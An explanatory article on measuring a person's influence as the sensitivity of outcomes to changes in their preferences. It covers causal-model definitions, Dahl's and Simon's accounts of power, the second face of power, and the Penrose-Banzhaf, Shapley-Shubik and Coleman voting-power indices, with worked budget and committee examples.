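# Influence as the sensitivity of outcomes to changes in people's preferences

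## What it means to measure influence by changing preferences

In political science, economics and democratic theory, one way to measure a person's influence over an outcome is to ask how much the outcome would change if that person's preferences were different. A resident who likes the town budget has no influence over it if the budget would have been the same had she wanted something else. The idea dates from political science in the 1930s. Voting theorists turned it into numerical indices from the 1940s onwards, philosophers have argued over how much of political equality it captures, and since about 2020 researchers have applied it to people's influence over AI systems.

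In this literature, a preference is a person's ranking of the possible outcomes. When the outcomes lie on a scale, such as a sum of money, writers often represent the whole ranking with one number, the person's ideal point. This is the outcome she likes best, and she likes other outcomes less the further they are from it. Many writers say "power" for what others call influence.

### The definition and its formula

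Görlach and Motz (2024), in *A General Measure of Bargaining Power for Non-cooperative Games*, consider three allied countries that must agree on a response to foreign aggression. One is hawkish, one is dovish, and one prefers a measured response. If the alliance settles on the measured response, an observer who sees only this result cannot tell whether the moderate country dominates the alliance or the hawk and the dove compromised. The way to find out is to make the moderate country hawkish or dovish instead, keep everything else the same, and work out the new agreement. The moderate country has little influence if the agreement barely changes, and it is decisive if the agreement always matches its new preference.

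Twenty years earlier, Napel and Widgrén (2004), in *Power Measurement as Sensitivity Analysis*, had put this reasoning into a formula. Write x for the outcome, pᵢ for person i's ideal point and p₋ᵢ for the ideal points of everybody else. If i's ideal point moves from pᵢ to pᵢ′ while p₋ᵢ stays put, then

influence of i = [ x(pᵢ′, p₋ᵢ) − x(pᵢ, p₋ᵢ) ] ÷ [ pᵢ′ − pᵢ ]

The numerator is the gap between the actual outcome and what Napel and Widgrén call the shadow outcome, the one that would have come about if the person's preference had been different. Dividing by the change in preference makes large and small changes comparable. A value of 1 means the outcome moves as far as the preference and in the same direction, 0 means it doesn't move, and a negative value means it moves in the opposite direction. As the change in preference shrinks towards zero, the ratio becomes the derivative of the outcome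 with respect to that person's ideal point.

The division makes sense only if outcomes and preferences share a common scale, and a choice among three candidates has no such scale. Basteck and Lojkine (2025), in *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms*, avoid this problem by using a person's menu, the set of outcomes that arise as her preferences vary while everybody else's stay fixed. In a yes-or-no vote, a voter's menu contains both results if she can tip the decision and only one if she cannot.

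### The town budget

Five residents have to settle their town's annual budget. They want 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9 million, and the town adopts the median, or middle figure, which is 5 million. The statistician Francis Galton recommended this rule in 1907 for juries assessing damages and councils fixing sums of money, as Karl Pearson relates in his *Life and Letters of Francis Galton*. Galton's reason was that a majority finds any other figure too low or too high. A proposal to spend 6 million, for example, would lose by three votes to two, because the residents who want 2, 4 and 5 million all prefer 5 million to 6 million.

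| Change in preferences | Budget (millions) | Change in budget ÷ change in preference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | – |
| The resident at 9 moves to 10 | 5 | 0 |
| The resident at 9 moves to 1 | 4 | 1/8 |
| The resident at 5 moves to 6 | 6 | 1 |
| All five residents move up by 1 | 6 | 1 |

The resident who prefers 9 million could raise her preference to 10 million, or to 100 million, without changing the budget, because she is already above the median. If she lowers it to 1 million, the preferences become 1, 2, 4, 5 and 7, and the median falls from 5 million to 4 million. The budget therefore falls by 1 million when her preference falls by 8 million.

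If the town instead took the average of the same five residents' preferences, the budget would be 5.4 million and each resident would have an influence of one fifth, however far their preferred budget was from the middle. If one resident's preference changed from 9 to 30 million, the budget would rise to 9.6 million. Pearson's chapter *Statistical Investigations* quotes Galton's complaint that the average "gives a voting power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness."

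### Causal models, interventions and counterfactuals

The phrase "if her preferences were different" concerns something that did not happen, and working out what would have followed takes some account of what depends on what. A structural causal model provides that account. It is a set of variables together with equations, one for each variable whose value depends on others in the model, with the effect on the left of the equation and its direct causes on the right. For the town, three variables are enough:

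Preferences → Decisions → Outcome

The preferences are the residents' five ideal points, which are set outside the model. The decisions are their five votes, and each resident votes for her ideal point. The outcome is the budget, which equals the median vote. Arrows mark direct dependence, so there is no arrow from preferences to the budget, because preferences affect it only through the votes.

It is reasonable to assume that people vote sincerely under this rule. The resident at 9 could lower the budget by voting for less than 5, but she cannot raise it, so she gains nothing by misstating what she wants. Economists call such a rule strategy-proof. Basteck and Lojkine include only strategy-proof rules in their menus, so changes in what people want are equivalent to changes in what they report.

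Intervening on a variable means setting its value from outside, which overrides its usual causes and leaves every other equation unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of a cook who pours kerosene into a gas grill and strikes a match. This sets the flame without touching the gas knob, and the meat cooks according to the flame. In the town, suppose the clerk loses the ballots and writes down "3" five times. The votes are now all 3 regardless of what anybody wants, so the arrow from preferences to decisions is gone and the budget is 3 million. The residents still want 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9, because an intervention only affects variables further along the arrows.

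A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened had something been different, and a model lets us calculate whether it is true. To check the claim "had the resident at 9 wanted 1, the budget would have been 4", we set that resident's ideal point to 1, keep the other four unchanged, and solve for the votes and then the budget. The budget is 4, so the claim is true. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses such models to study the incentives of AI systems and writes an intervention that sets X to x as do(X = x). In this notation, influence is the budget under do(P = p′) minus the budget under do(P = p), all divided by p′ − p. The paper also gives a yes-or-no version, in which a decision rule responds to a variable if some intervention on that variable, in some state of the background conditions, would change the decision.

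Budgets and preferences can move together even when preferences have no influence on the budget, so observing a correlation is not enough to measure influence. Suppose an expert sets the budget by the annual flood forecast, and the residents read the same forecast. In wet years the residents want to spend more and the expert spends more, so the correlation could be perfect over decades. But the forecast causes both changes, and if an intervention raised the residents' ideal points while leaving the forecast unchanged, the budget would not move. The philosopher James Woodward proposed treating an intervention as a process that operates independently of the other variables in the model, and philosophers dispute whether a change of preference can ever meet that standard.

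### Congruence without influence

If an expert who always sets the budget at 5 million replaced the vote, the budget would still miss the residents' ideal points by 3, 1, 0, 2 and 4 million. Congruence, the match between outcomes and preferences regardless of what produces it, would therefore be the same. But the expert's budget would stay at 5 million under every change in the table, so the five residents would have no influence, individually or together.

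A budget can be just as congruent with residents' preferences when their influence is negative. Suppose an official sets the budget by subtracting the median preference from 10 million. He too arrives at 5 million. If all five residents come to want a million more, he spends a million less, so their joint influence is −1. The same budget and the same preferences are therefore compatible with influence of 1, 0 or −1, and we can't tell which it is from the match between them.

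Economists have repeatedly run into this gap when measuring power by results. In an example from Görlach and Motz, two players divide a cake and each wants as much of it as possible. With probability 0.9, player 1 gets the whole cake. Otherwise, player 2 proposes a split, and if player 1 refuses it, both get nothing. Player 2 proposes to keep everything, and player 1, who would gain nothing by refusing, accepts. The conventional measure, a player's expected share, gives player 1 a bargaining power of 0.9. Görlach and Motz's measure gives player 1 zero, because the division would be the same even if player 1 wanted to give player 2 all the cake. They acknowledge arguments for either approach.

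Averaging over many situations does not remove the problem. In 1999, Steunenberg and colleagues proposed measuring power by the average distance between a player's ideal point and the outcome, with a shorter distance meaning more power. Napel and Widgrén responded with the example of a group of boys deciding what to do in the afternoon. Their leader makes a proposal and the boys accept it by majority. The leader's little brother then joins the group but has no say. Since he shares his brother's tastes more often than the other boys do, the chosen activities are closer to his wishes on average, and the index ranks him above boys who vote. *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority*, which covers voters whose ballots may depend on one another, makes a similar distinction. A voter who never changes the result has zero influence under every pattern of voting. The voter's "effect" is a separate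 quantity, and may be the one that corresponds to satisfaction with the decision.

Still, congruence and influence are related. Basteck and Lojkine compare pairs of strategy-proof rules, assuming that any outcome could be a person's favourite. They prove that one rule gives a person results at least as good as the other, whatever she and everybody else want, exactly when it gives her at least as large a menu in every situation. The expert's fixed budget suits the town tolerably well while the median preference is 5 million. If all five residents came to want 9 million, the vote would give them that budget, while the expert's would be 4 million away from it.

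Their examples of welfare without power need more care. One is a citizen without a vote who happens to agree with the majority. She plainly has no influence. Another is the slave of a benevolent master. If the master has fixed ideas of what is good for the slave, and the slave happens to share them, the slave has no influence either. But if the master would grant whatever the slave came to want, the outcome depends on the slave's preferences, and by the formula the slave has a great deal of influence. Republican philosophers regard this result as a reason to reject sensitivity as a full account of power.

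### Choices the definition leaves open

Applying the formula requires first choosing which change in preferences to consider, and the most basic choice is whose preferences change. If all five residents wanted a budget of 5 million, none of them could alter it alone, but if they all moved to 6 million the budget would follow, so each would have no influence while the group had full influence. Individuals also differ in influence. *Sensitivity of collective outcomes identifies pivotal components* (2019), a study of courts, legislatures and Twitter communities, found signs that institutional differences partly shape which members matter, although median voters are conventionally considered the power brokers. Its results for Twitter suggest that group behaviour may be much more sensitive to a few users than to the rest.

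The size and direction of the change also matter. For a small change, the resident at 9 has an influence of 0 and the resident at 5 an influence of 1. If any change is allowed, the resident at 9 can bring about any budget from 4 to 5 million, and the resident at 5 any budget from 4 to 7 million. Görlach and Motz acknowledge that the researcher must judge which range of preferences is relevant. The formal measures in use differ mainly in the range they adopt.

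Measuring influence also requires a choice about how to treat everyone else's preferences. Holding them at their actual values gives influence in the situation at hand (ex post power), while averaging over the values they might take gives ex ante power. *Influence in Weighted Committees* (2019), which studies committees whose members may hold different numbers of votes, averages over every possible combination of rankings and every change in one member's ranking. It then rescales the result so that a member whose preferences never make a difference scores 0 and a dictator scores 1. In the town, if all five ideal points were drawn at random from the same range, each resident would have the middle one in one case out of five, so each resident's small-change influence would average one fifth.

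Matthew Braham and Manfred Holler would go further and exclude preferences altogether. They see power as a generic ability, and a person's preferences as irrelevant to how much of it she has. By the voting rule alone, the residents at 5 and 9 have equal power, since each casts one of five votes. Napel and Widgrén's *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index* (2005) calls this exclusion dogmatic. Part of the disagreement disappears once both sides say whether they mean ability across all possible situations or the response of one outcome in one situation. Averaging across situations makes the five residents equal again, while the unaveraged figures show why only one of them can nudge the budget this year.

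Holding other people's preferences fixed also excludes persuasion. Suppose the resident at 9 moves to 10 and persuades the resident at 5 to want 6, which raises the budget to 6 million. If the model has an arrow from her preferences to her neighbour's, intervening on hers alone also changes the neighbour's, and her influence is 1. If the intervention also holds the neighbour at 5, her influence is 0. Both calculations are legitimate, but only the first includes her influence through persuasion.

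Persuasion takes time, but the formula doesn't specify when preferences change or when the outcome is measured. A resident who changes her mind the day after the vote can't affect this year's budget. Over ten years she might organise her street or stand for the council, and a longer period gives her preferences more ways to affect the outcome.

A person's influence also depends on whether others know that her preferences have changed. Suppose the town drops the median rule, and a manager who wants to spend 9 million makes a single take-it-or-leave-it proposal. It needs four votes out of five, and if it fails the budget is zero. This is a version of a game that Napel and Widgrén analyse. The manager can do without the vote of the resident at 2 but needs that of the resident at 4, who likes a budget of 8 million as much as a budget of zero. The manager therefore proposes 8 million, and it passes.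 If the resident at 4 moves to 4.25 and the manager knows, the manager proposes 8.5 million. The budget rises by twice the change in her preference, so her influence is 2. If she keeps the change to herself, the manager still proposes 8 million, she still votes for it, and her influence is 0.

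## Anticipated reactions and the first causal definitions of power, 1937 to 1968

In the take-it-or-leave-it game, the resident who wants 4 million never opposes the manager, because he proposes 8 million, the most he expects her to accept. Anyone reading the town's records would see him make proposals and her accept them.

Carl Friedrich, a political scientist at Harvard, named this pattern the rule of anticipated reactions in *Constitutional Government and Politics* (1937). People fit their conduct to what they expect others to want or do, so one person can influence another without giving an order or making a threat. This makes it hard to measure influence by recording who did what, because the better people are at anticipating one another, the fewer vetoes, threats and defeats there are to record.

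### Simon on which way causation runs

Herbert Simon addressed this difficulty in "Notes on the Observation and Measurement of Political Power" (1953). He treated A's power over B as an asymmetric relation, in which B's behavior depends on A's in a way that A's does not depend on B's. He viewed causes in general similarly, as variables that come earlier than others in an ordered set of equations. William Riker (1964), in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, repeats Simon's simplest example, in which poor growing weather leads to a small wheat crop, which raises the price of wheat. The causal order is clear because the price has no effect on the weather.

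Anticipation makes it hard to tell cause from effect. The manager makes his proposal before the resident votes, but its size depends on how he expects her to vote. If he predicts her vote correctly, the records could mean either that she accepts whatever he proposes or that he proposes only what she will accept.

Simon's solution was to study the system before it settles, while some people's expectations are still wrong. Suppose the resident who wants 4 million comes to want 3.5 million without the manager knowing. She now likes 7 million as much as no budget at all, so she votes against the usual 8 million. The manager needs her vote, so the proposal fails and the town gets no budget that year. The next year he proposes 7 million. We can now see that his proposals depend on her preference. He lowered his proposal by 1 million after her preference fell by half a million, so her influence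 is 2. But researchers using this method have to wait for the manager to make a mistake, which rarely happens if he knows the town well.

### Dahl's difference between two probabilities

In *The Concept of Power* (1957), Robert Dahl defined one person's power over another as how far the first, A, can make the second, B, act in a way that B otherwise would not. Political scientists still commonly start from this definition. Under it, a man on a street corner who "commands" drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, because they would have kept to the right anyway. A policeman does have power over drivers when he makes them turn at a junction where most usually go straight.

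To turn this into a quantity, Dahl compared two probabilities. Write w for something A might do and x for B's response. Then

M = P(B does x, given that A does w) − P(B does x, given that A does not do w)

where M stands for *Macht*, the German word for power. Suppose the chance that the Senate votes to raise taxes is 0.4 if the president appeals for the increase on national television and 0.1 if he does not. The president's power over the Senate in this matter, by means of such an appeal, is 0.3.

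Dahl's other example is a student called Jones, who has a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl politely asks him to read it and the chance stays at 1 in 100, M is 0 and Dahl has no power over Jones by that means. If Dahl threatens to fail him and the chance rises to 99 in 100, M is 0.98. M can also be negative. If a son would otherwise have stayed at home, but always goes swimming when his father asks him to stay and mow the lawn, the father's power is −1. Dahl noted that the measure does not depend on what the father intends. Riker added that a father who understood his son's reaction could get the lawn mown by telling him not to do it.

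A value of M means little on its own, so Dahl wanted it to come with a description of A's resources, the means by which A uses them, and the range of responses that A can affect. He could bring ten students to a Friday examination, and the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the parking limit. He thought nobody could say whether he or the police had more power unless they were willing to treat the two groups of students and the two responses as comparable.

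He also required that, in any case of power, A's attempt come before B's response and that there be some connection between them. The timing matters, for example, when a company's president announces policies that the senior staff always carry out. If the head of sales suggested every one of those policies beforehand, the president looks much less powerful.

Dahl's definition refers to what B "would not otherwise do", but he deliberately avoided calling power a kind of cause. In the Jones example he stipulates that nothing else relevant in the student's circumstances has changed, which makes the threat equivalent to an intervention. In historical records, other relevant circumstances may differ too, since presidents may tend to go on television when the Senate is already close to agreeing.

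### Ranking the Senate

With James March and David Nasatir, Dahl tried to apply the idea to the United States Senate. They ranked the 34 senators who served continuously from early 1946 to late 1954, separately on foreign policy and on tax and economic policy, using votes and bill classifications from the *Congressional Quarterly Almanac*.

In principle, the measure needs three probabilities for each senator: the chance that the Senate passes a bill when he works for it (p₁), when he works against it (p₂) and when he does nothing (p₃). His power as a supporter is p₁ − p₃ and his power as an opponent is p₃ − p₂. If the three probabilities were 0.7, 0.4 and 0.5, he would score 0.2 as a supporter and 0.1 as an opponent. The sum of the two scores is p₁ − p₂, here 0.3, which does not depend on p₃. This helped because nobody had recorded what senators did before each vote, and a vote for or against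 a bill cannot show that a senator did nothing. The researchers therefore used his vote as a proxy for what he had done beforehand.

They then compared senators in pairs. In the ordinary case, Walter George ranks above William Knowland if the Senate is more likely to pass a bill that George favours and Knowland opposes than one that Knowland favours and George opposes. The 34 senators form 561 pairs, and the researchers tabulated 158 of them for foreign policy and 206 for taxation.

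George came first on tax and economic policy and near the top on foreign policy. Pat McCarran came last on foreign policy but seventh on taxation, which supports Dahl's warning that a power score applies only to a particular range of decisions. Dahl found the rankings roughly consistent with general knowledge of the Senate. This is a modest check, since a method that only identified senators who were usually on the winning side might also pass it.

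Dahl also saw this danger and called it the problem of the chameleon. A chameleon is a senator who takes no position beforehand, guesses how the majority will vote and votes the same way. If the Senate passes 60 bills out of 100 and he always guesses correctly, he votes for those 60 and against the other 40. Then p₁ is 1 and p₂ is 0, which gives him the highest possible score although he has affected nobody. The Senate has influenced him, but the records conceal the direction of influence, as Simon had described. A variant is the satellite, a senator who always follows one colleague. If Clyde Hoey had copied George, he would have ranked as high as George did. Dahl had no evidence that Hoey did so, but Hoey was in the top group on both subjects, along with George and Burnet Maybank.

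Dahl's solution was to treat a chameleon's votes as inaction and leave them out. This works in theory, but it requires observing what senators did before each vote, and he doubted that anyone would ever have such observations in large numbers. He ended the paper with a dialogue in which one speaker proposes giving up the concept of power and the other replies that it at least provides a standard for judging the makeshift measures researchers actually use.

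### Power over people and power over outcomes

March measured influence by how far a person's choice narrows the possible outcomes. In Riker's account, one role has at least as much influence as another if the same behaviour leaves no larger a set of possible outcomes when the first role chooses it than when the second does. Suppose a town manager sets the budget alone after hearing the clerk's advice. If the manager chooses a cut, a cut is the only possible result, but if the clerk recommends one, the manager may still decide either way, so the clerk has less influence. Unlike Basteck and Lojkine's menus, March's sets contain the outcomes that others can still bring about after a person has acted, so a smaller set means more influence.

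Riker compared March's measure with an index for voting bodies and with definitions by Dahl, the psychologist Dorwin Cartwright and the sociologist Georg Karlsson. He found at least four different meanings of power among the five. In his test case, three people have equal chances to influence an outcome and no chance to influence one another. The voting index gives each a power of one third, and March's measure ranks them as equals. Under the definitions of Dahl, Cartwright and Karlsson, none of them has any power, because these definitions concern what one person can do to another.

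Riker traced the disagreement to two ideas of cause. In the first, a cause is like a recipe, so heat makes iron glow because you can make iron glow by heating it. A recipe takes everything else as given, and Riker objected that Simon's wheat example assumes a stable demand for wheat, although a change in demand would also move the price. The second treats a cause as a necessary and sufficient condition, so a statement of the cause has to include everything the effect required. Riker wrote that his first impulse was to banish the notion of power altogether. Failing that, he wanted definitions of power to concern outcomes and to aim at complete explanation.

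The sensitivity of outcomes to preferences combines parts of both approaches. It measures effects on outcomes, so it can attribute influence to voters who have no power over one another. But it finds those effects by changing one thing and keeping the rest fixed, as in a recipe. Riker's complaint about the wheat example therefore applies to it too, and the result depends on whether the model includes the other variables that matter.

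### New Haven and the second face of power

In *Who Governs?* (1961), his book on New Haven, Dahl roughly measured people's influence by how often they successfully initiated an important policy, with or without opposition, or vetoed a policy that someone else had initiated. Mayor Richard Lee had set up the Citizens Action Commission, a body of prominent citizens, to back his redevelopment plans. By Dahl's test the commission was virtually powerless, because it neither initiated nor vetoed anything of substance.

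Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz (1962), in *Two Faces of Power*, pointed to Dahl's own remark that Lee was particularly skilful at estimating what the commission would support or reject. They argued that its inactivity might show weakness, but might as plausibly show that it was so powerful that Lee never proposed anything it would oppose. Dahl's evidence was not enough to decide between the two readings. Simon's method would have required a case in which Lee misjudged the commission, and a skilful mayor rarely makes such mistakes.

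Bachrach and Baratz's main objection concerned issues that never come up for decision. New Haven's leading businessmen, whom Dahl called the Economic Notables, opposed tax increases and therefore any spending beyond minimal city services. Mayors found it expedient to reassure them by appointing businessmen to the Board of Finance. Dahl discussed past changes in tax rates in general terms, but he did not examine the board's actual decisions or their effect on the public schools. Bachrach and Baratz argued that power has a second face, in which people sustain the values and procedures that keep certain issues out of public debate. When this succeeds completely, no decision will reveal it. The people who benefit may not be aware of their dominance if nobody has ever seriously challenged it.

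Bachrach and Baratz made their argument during a dispute between sociologists, who tended to find that a small elite ran American cities, and political scientists such as Dahl, who tended to find power widely spread. Stone (2006) describes it as a third way, neither elitist nor pluralist. Dahl had conceded in 1958 that an elite might shape a community's opinions so thoroughly that a false consensus resulted, but he maintained that only examining concrete decisions could confirm this. Bachrach and Baratz thought this missed the point because they were concerned with matters on which nobody made a decision. Critics asked how anyone could establish that a non-event had occurred. Bachrach and Baratz accepted that they had to answer this, and they went on to study how Baltimore dealt with poverty.

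In *Some questions about the concept of power* (*Behavioral Science*, 1968), Jack Nagel directed the complaint about anticipation at Dahl's definition itself. Dahl required a positive action by the person with power and a demonstrable connection between that person and the one who responds. Nagel argued that these conditions exclude influence through anticipated reactions and through the manipulation of information. To include both, he proposed modifying the economist John Harsanyi's version of the definition, which added the costs of using power.

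Dahl's measure, M, cannot detect such influence because it is a difference between cases in which A acts and cases in which A does not. If the commission never vetoes anything, there are no cases of the first kind, so the difference cannot be calculated. Counting the commission's silence as an act would not help, because it is equally silent whether Lee fears it or ignores it. The rule about timing is also a problem, since Lee trims his plans before the commission has done anything.

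If the person acts only occasionally, the measure can be badly wrong. Suppose senators draft 100 bills, of which a powerful colleague favours 50 and opposes 50. The Senate would pass all the bills he favours and 20 of those he opposes, but he could defeat the other 30. If all 100 came to a vote, p₁ would be 1 and p₂ would be 20 out of 50, or 0.4, so his score would be 0.6. Now suppose the sponsors foresee the 30 defeats and drop those bills. The remaining 70 all pass, including the 20 he votes against, so both probabilities are 1. His score is 0, the same as that of someone with no power, even though his opposition stopped 30 bills. The measure errs in the opposite direction for the chameleon, who gets the highest possible score without affecting anything.

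A patient researcher might find the abandoned drafts and interview their sponsors. That would reveal some of the influence that works through anticipation, but it would miss the proposals that nobody thought worth drafting, which are the ones that interested Bachrach and Baratz.

The 30 bills count toward the senator's influence again if we vary what he wants and leave open what he does about it. If he had liked them, sponsors who knew this would have introduced them and the Senate would have passed them, even if he had made no speech and asked nobody for a vote. In the 1970s Nagel redefined power in terms of preferences, and later researchers used close elections to study what happens when an office passes to someone who wants different things.

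## Voting power as the chance of casting the deciding vote, 1946 to 1971

Dahl and his colleagues needed years of Senate votes to estimate who had influence, and even then they could not distinguish an influential senator from a chameleon. Voting theorists instead started from the rules that turn votes into decisions. They calculated how often a change in one person's vote would change the result, averaging over the ways everybody else might vote. This figure, called a power index, can be calculated without knowing what anybody wants.

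In *Voting Power Measurement*, Felsenthal and Machover (2004) trace the idea to Luther Martin, a Maryland delegate to the Constitutional Convention of 1787, who feared that large states voting as blocs would have too much power. They credit the first scientific treatment to Lionel Penrose, a British psychiatrist and geneticist. In 1946 Penrose was thinking about how countries should vote in a world assembly such as the new United Nations.

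### The deciding vote

Suppose a committee has three members. A has 50 votes, B has 49 and C has 1, and a proposal needs 51 votes to pass. A can pass a proposal with either B or C, but B and C together have only 50 votes. B's 49 votes therefore give B no more power than C's single vote gives C.

Penrose assumed that each of the other voters is equally likely to vote yes or no, independently of the rest. A member's power is then the probability that the others divide in such a way that the member's own vote settles the matter. In modern notation,

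PBᵢ = (1 ÷ 2ⁿ⁻¹) × Σ [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of members, and the sum runs over every group S that leaves out member i, including the empty group. The value v(S) is 1 if the members of S can pass a proposal by voting yes together, and 0 otherwise. The bracket equals 1 only when S cannot pass a proposal alone but can with i.

B and C can vote in four ways. A's vote makes no difference if both vote no, but it decides the result in the other three cases, so A's power is 3/4. B's vote matters only when A votes yes and C votes no, so B's power is 1/4. By the same reasoning, C's power is 1/4.

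A member with a smaller share of the votes can also have no power. *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (Mascareñas-Pazos, Lorenzo-Freire and Alonso-Meijide, 2025) gives the example of three members with 4, 2 and 1 votes who decide by simple majority. The member with 4 votes always wins, so the other two have no power, although they hold three of the seven votes. In large bodies the gap between weight and power tends to shrink. *LS Penrose's limit theorem* (Lindner and Machover, 2004) proves for some special cases that, if the quota stays at half the total weight, the ratio of two voters' powers approaches the ratio of their weights as the number of voters grows.

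Penrose first defined a voter's power as the amount by which their chance of being on the winning side exceeds one half. In 1952 he doubled this figure, making it equal to the probability of casting the deciding vote. In the committee, A is on the winning side with probability 7/8, and B and C each with probability 5/8. Subtracting one half and doubling gives 3/4 for A and 1/4 each for B and C, as before.

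The equality depends on Penrose's assumption about how people vote. If B always wants whatever A wants, B is always on the winning side, and the success formula gives B a power of 1. Much of this success would come from sharing A's tastes, as it does for the leader's little brother. But changing B's vote alone would change the result only when A votes yes and C votes no, which happens a quarter of the time.

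John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, arrived at much the same measure in 1965 without knowing of Penrose's work. The Supreme Court had recently ruled that one person's vote should be worth as much as another's, as far as possible, and Banzhaf doubted that legislatures could achieve this by giving their members different numbers of votes. He counted the combinations of votes in which a legislator could change the result, and at first he said he was assuming nothing about how likely each combination was. Felsenthal and Machover point out that without such an assumption he had no justification for counting them all equally. By 1968 he was calling the combinations equally likely.

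Many later users rescaled the Penrose-Banzhaf values to add up to 1, which turns 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4 into 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. The rescaled figures are shares of a total that changes with the rules, so comparing them across rules can mislead. In an example from Felsenthal and Machover, three members with one vote each must all agree, and a fourth member has no vote. The first member's power is 1/4, and her share of the total is one third. If the fourth member also receives a vote and the quota stays at three, the first member's power rises to 3/8, but her share falls to one quarter.

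### The order in which supporters join

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a different index in 1954. They imagined members declaring their support one at a time. The pivotal member is the one whose votes bring the total up to the quota, and a member's index is the proportion of all possible orders in which that member is pivotal.

The three members of the committee can join in six orders. B is pivotal only in the order A, B, C, and C only in the order A, C, B. A is pivotal in the other four. The Shapley-Shubik values are therefore 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The general formula is

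SSᵢ = Σ [ s! × (n − s − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where s is the number of members in S. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S join before i.

Napel (2017), in *Voting Power*, gives a reason to care about the order in which members join. If the most enthusiastic join first, the pivotal member is the least enthusiastic of those whose support is necessary, so the others must make concessions to that member. Shapley described the acquisition of power as the payoff of a voting game, and many readers took the index to be a member's expected share of a fixed prize.

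Felsenthal and Machover distinguish a share of a prize from influence over whether a proposal passes. Since the Shapley-Shubik values always add up to 1, each member of a five-person committee scores 1/5 whether the committee decides by majority or requires unanimity. The Penrose-Banzhaf value is 3/8 under majority rule, because the other four members split evenly in 6 of 16 cases. Under unanimity it is 1/16, because a member's vote matters only if the other four all vote yes. The Penrose-Banzhaf values are more informative about the influence of a single vote.

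### Averaging the effect of one person's preference

The bracket that appears in both formulas can be read in terms of preferences. A member's preference is 1 if they want the proposal to pass and 0 if they don't. Members have no reason to vote against their preferences, since a yes vote can never make a proposal fail. If they vote as they wish, the bracket is the change in the outcome when i's preference moves from 0 to 1 and everyone else's stays the same. Because the preference moves by exactly 1, the bracket is also i's influence by the sensitivity formula. Each index multiplies the bracket by a fraction, which is the probability that the members of S, and no others, want the proposal.

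The Penrose-Banzhaf index treats the other members' preferences as independent tosses of a fair coin. One way to obtain the Shapley-Shubik index is to suppose that every member supports the proposal with the same probability p, and that p is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. All members are then more likely to support a popular proposal and less likely to support an unpopular one, so unanimous support and unanimous opposition are more common than with coin tosses.

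| Others who want the proposal | Effect of moving A from no to yes | Probability with independent fair coins | Probability with a shared random p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| B only | 1 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| C only | 1 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Both | 1 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Expected effect | – | 3/4 | 2/3 |

### Large electorates

In an electorate of n people with one vote each, where n is odd, a voter decides a majority vote only if the other n − 1 people split evenly. Write n − 1 as 2k. With fair coins, the probability of k yes votes and k no votes is

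(2k)! ÷ (k! × k!) × (1/2)²ᵏ

Stirling's formula approximates m! as √(2πm) × (m/e)ᵐ when m is large. Substituting it for the three factorials and simplifying gives 1 ÷ √(πk). Since k is about n/2, the probability of casting the deciding vote is about √(2/(πn)). For a million voters, this is about 0.0008, or 1 in 1,250.

A voter's chance of casting the deciding vote falls with the square root of the electorate, so it is half as large in a country of 4 million as in a country of 1 million. Penrose concluded that if each country sends a delegate to an assembly to vote as its majority wishes, the larger country's delegate should have twice the voting power, not four times as much. Every citizen would then have about the same indirect influence.

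This result depends heavily on the assumption that each vote is a fair coin flip. If each of the other voters says yes with probability 0.51 instead of 0.5, the chance of an exact tie among a million voters falls from 0.0008 to about 10⁻⁹⁰. If voters instead share a random probability p of saying yes, the chance is exactly 1/n, or one in a million, because p is seldom close enough to one half. According to Napel, the rule for delegates also changes if voters choose a point on a scale and opinions within a country resemble one another. Equal influence then requires delegates' Shapley-Shubik values to be proportional to population.

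Penrose knew that people do not vote by tossing coins, but in 1952 he defended the assumption on the grounds that nobody can easily predict an elected representative's future decisions, so votes are more random than they appear to the voter. This defence is reasonable for designing an assembly that will vote on unknown questions for decades, but poor for estimating a citizen's influence on next week's election, when opinion polls already show who is ahead.

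### Coleman's power to act

In 1971 the sociologist James Coleman objected to treating a collective decision as a prize that the winners can divide as they like, because when a legislature passes a bill, the consequences fall on everybody. He was interested in who controls what the body does, and he also defined the body's own power to act as the number of winning combinations of members divided by the number of all combinations, which is 2ⁿ for n members.

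In the committee, A with B, A with C, and all three together can pass a proposal. These are three of the eight possible combinations of members, so Coleman's measure, the power to act, is 3/8. It would be 1/2 under a simple majority with one vote each, and 1/8 under unanimity. Under unanimity, the three members could still pass anything they all wanted, so the group as a whole would have complete influence. The 1/8 reflects how rarely their preferences would line up well enough for them to use it.

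He also divided an individual's power into the power to prevent action, which is the probability that a member's vote is decisive given that the proposal passes, and the power to initiate action, which is the same probability given that it fails. A belongs to all three winning combinations and can stop any of them by leaving, so A's power to prevent is 1. A could turn three of the five losing combinations into winning ones by joining, so A's power to initiate is 3/5. B and C each have a power to prevent of 1/3 and a power to initiate of 1/5. The Penrose-Banzhaf value of 3/4 doesn't distinguish A's veto from A's weaker ability to get proposals passed.

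### Preferences, procedures and strategy

By the 1990s, researchers were using these indices to study the Council of Ministers, where the governments of European Union countries vote on legislation. In 1995 Germany and the United Kingdom had ten votes each and Luxembourg had two, and a qualified majority required 62 of the 87 votes. Garrett and Tsebelis (1996), in *An institutional critique of intergovernmentalism*, argued that such studies exaggerated the power of large countries with extreme views, notably the United Kingdom, and understated the power of smaller countries with centrist views.

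Garrett and Tsebelis illustrated this with seven governments, numbered from the least to the most favourable to European integration. Each has one vote and a proposal needs five. The usual indices give every government one seventh of the power, because they treat all 21 five-member coalitions alike. But governments 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 can never form a coalition without government 5, because any change that both 4 and 6 prefer to the status quo will also appeal to 5. Only three five-member coalitions have no such gap: 1 to 5, 2 to 6 and 3 to 7. Garrett and Tsebelis counted how many of these three each government belongs to, which gave governments 1 to 7 power shares of 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 3/15, 3/15, 2/15 and 1/15.

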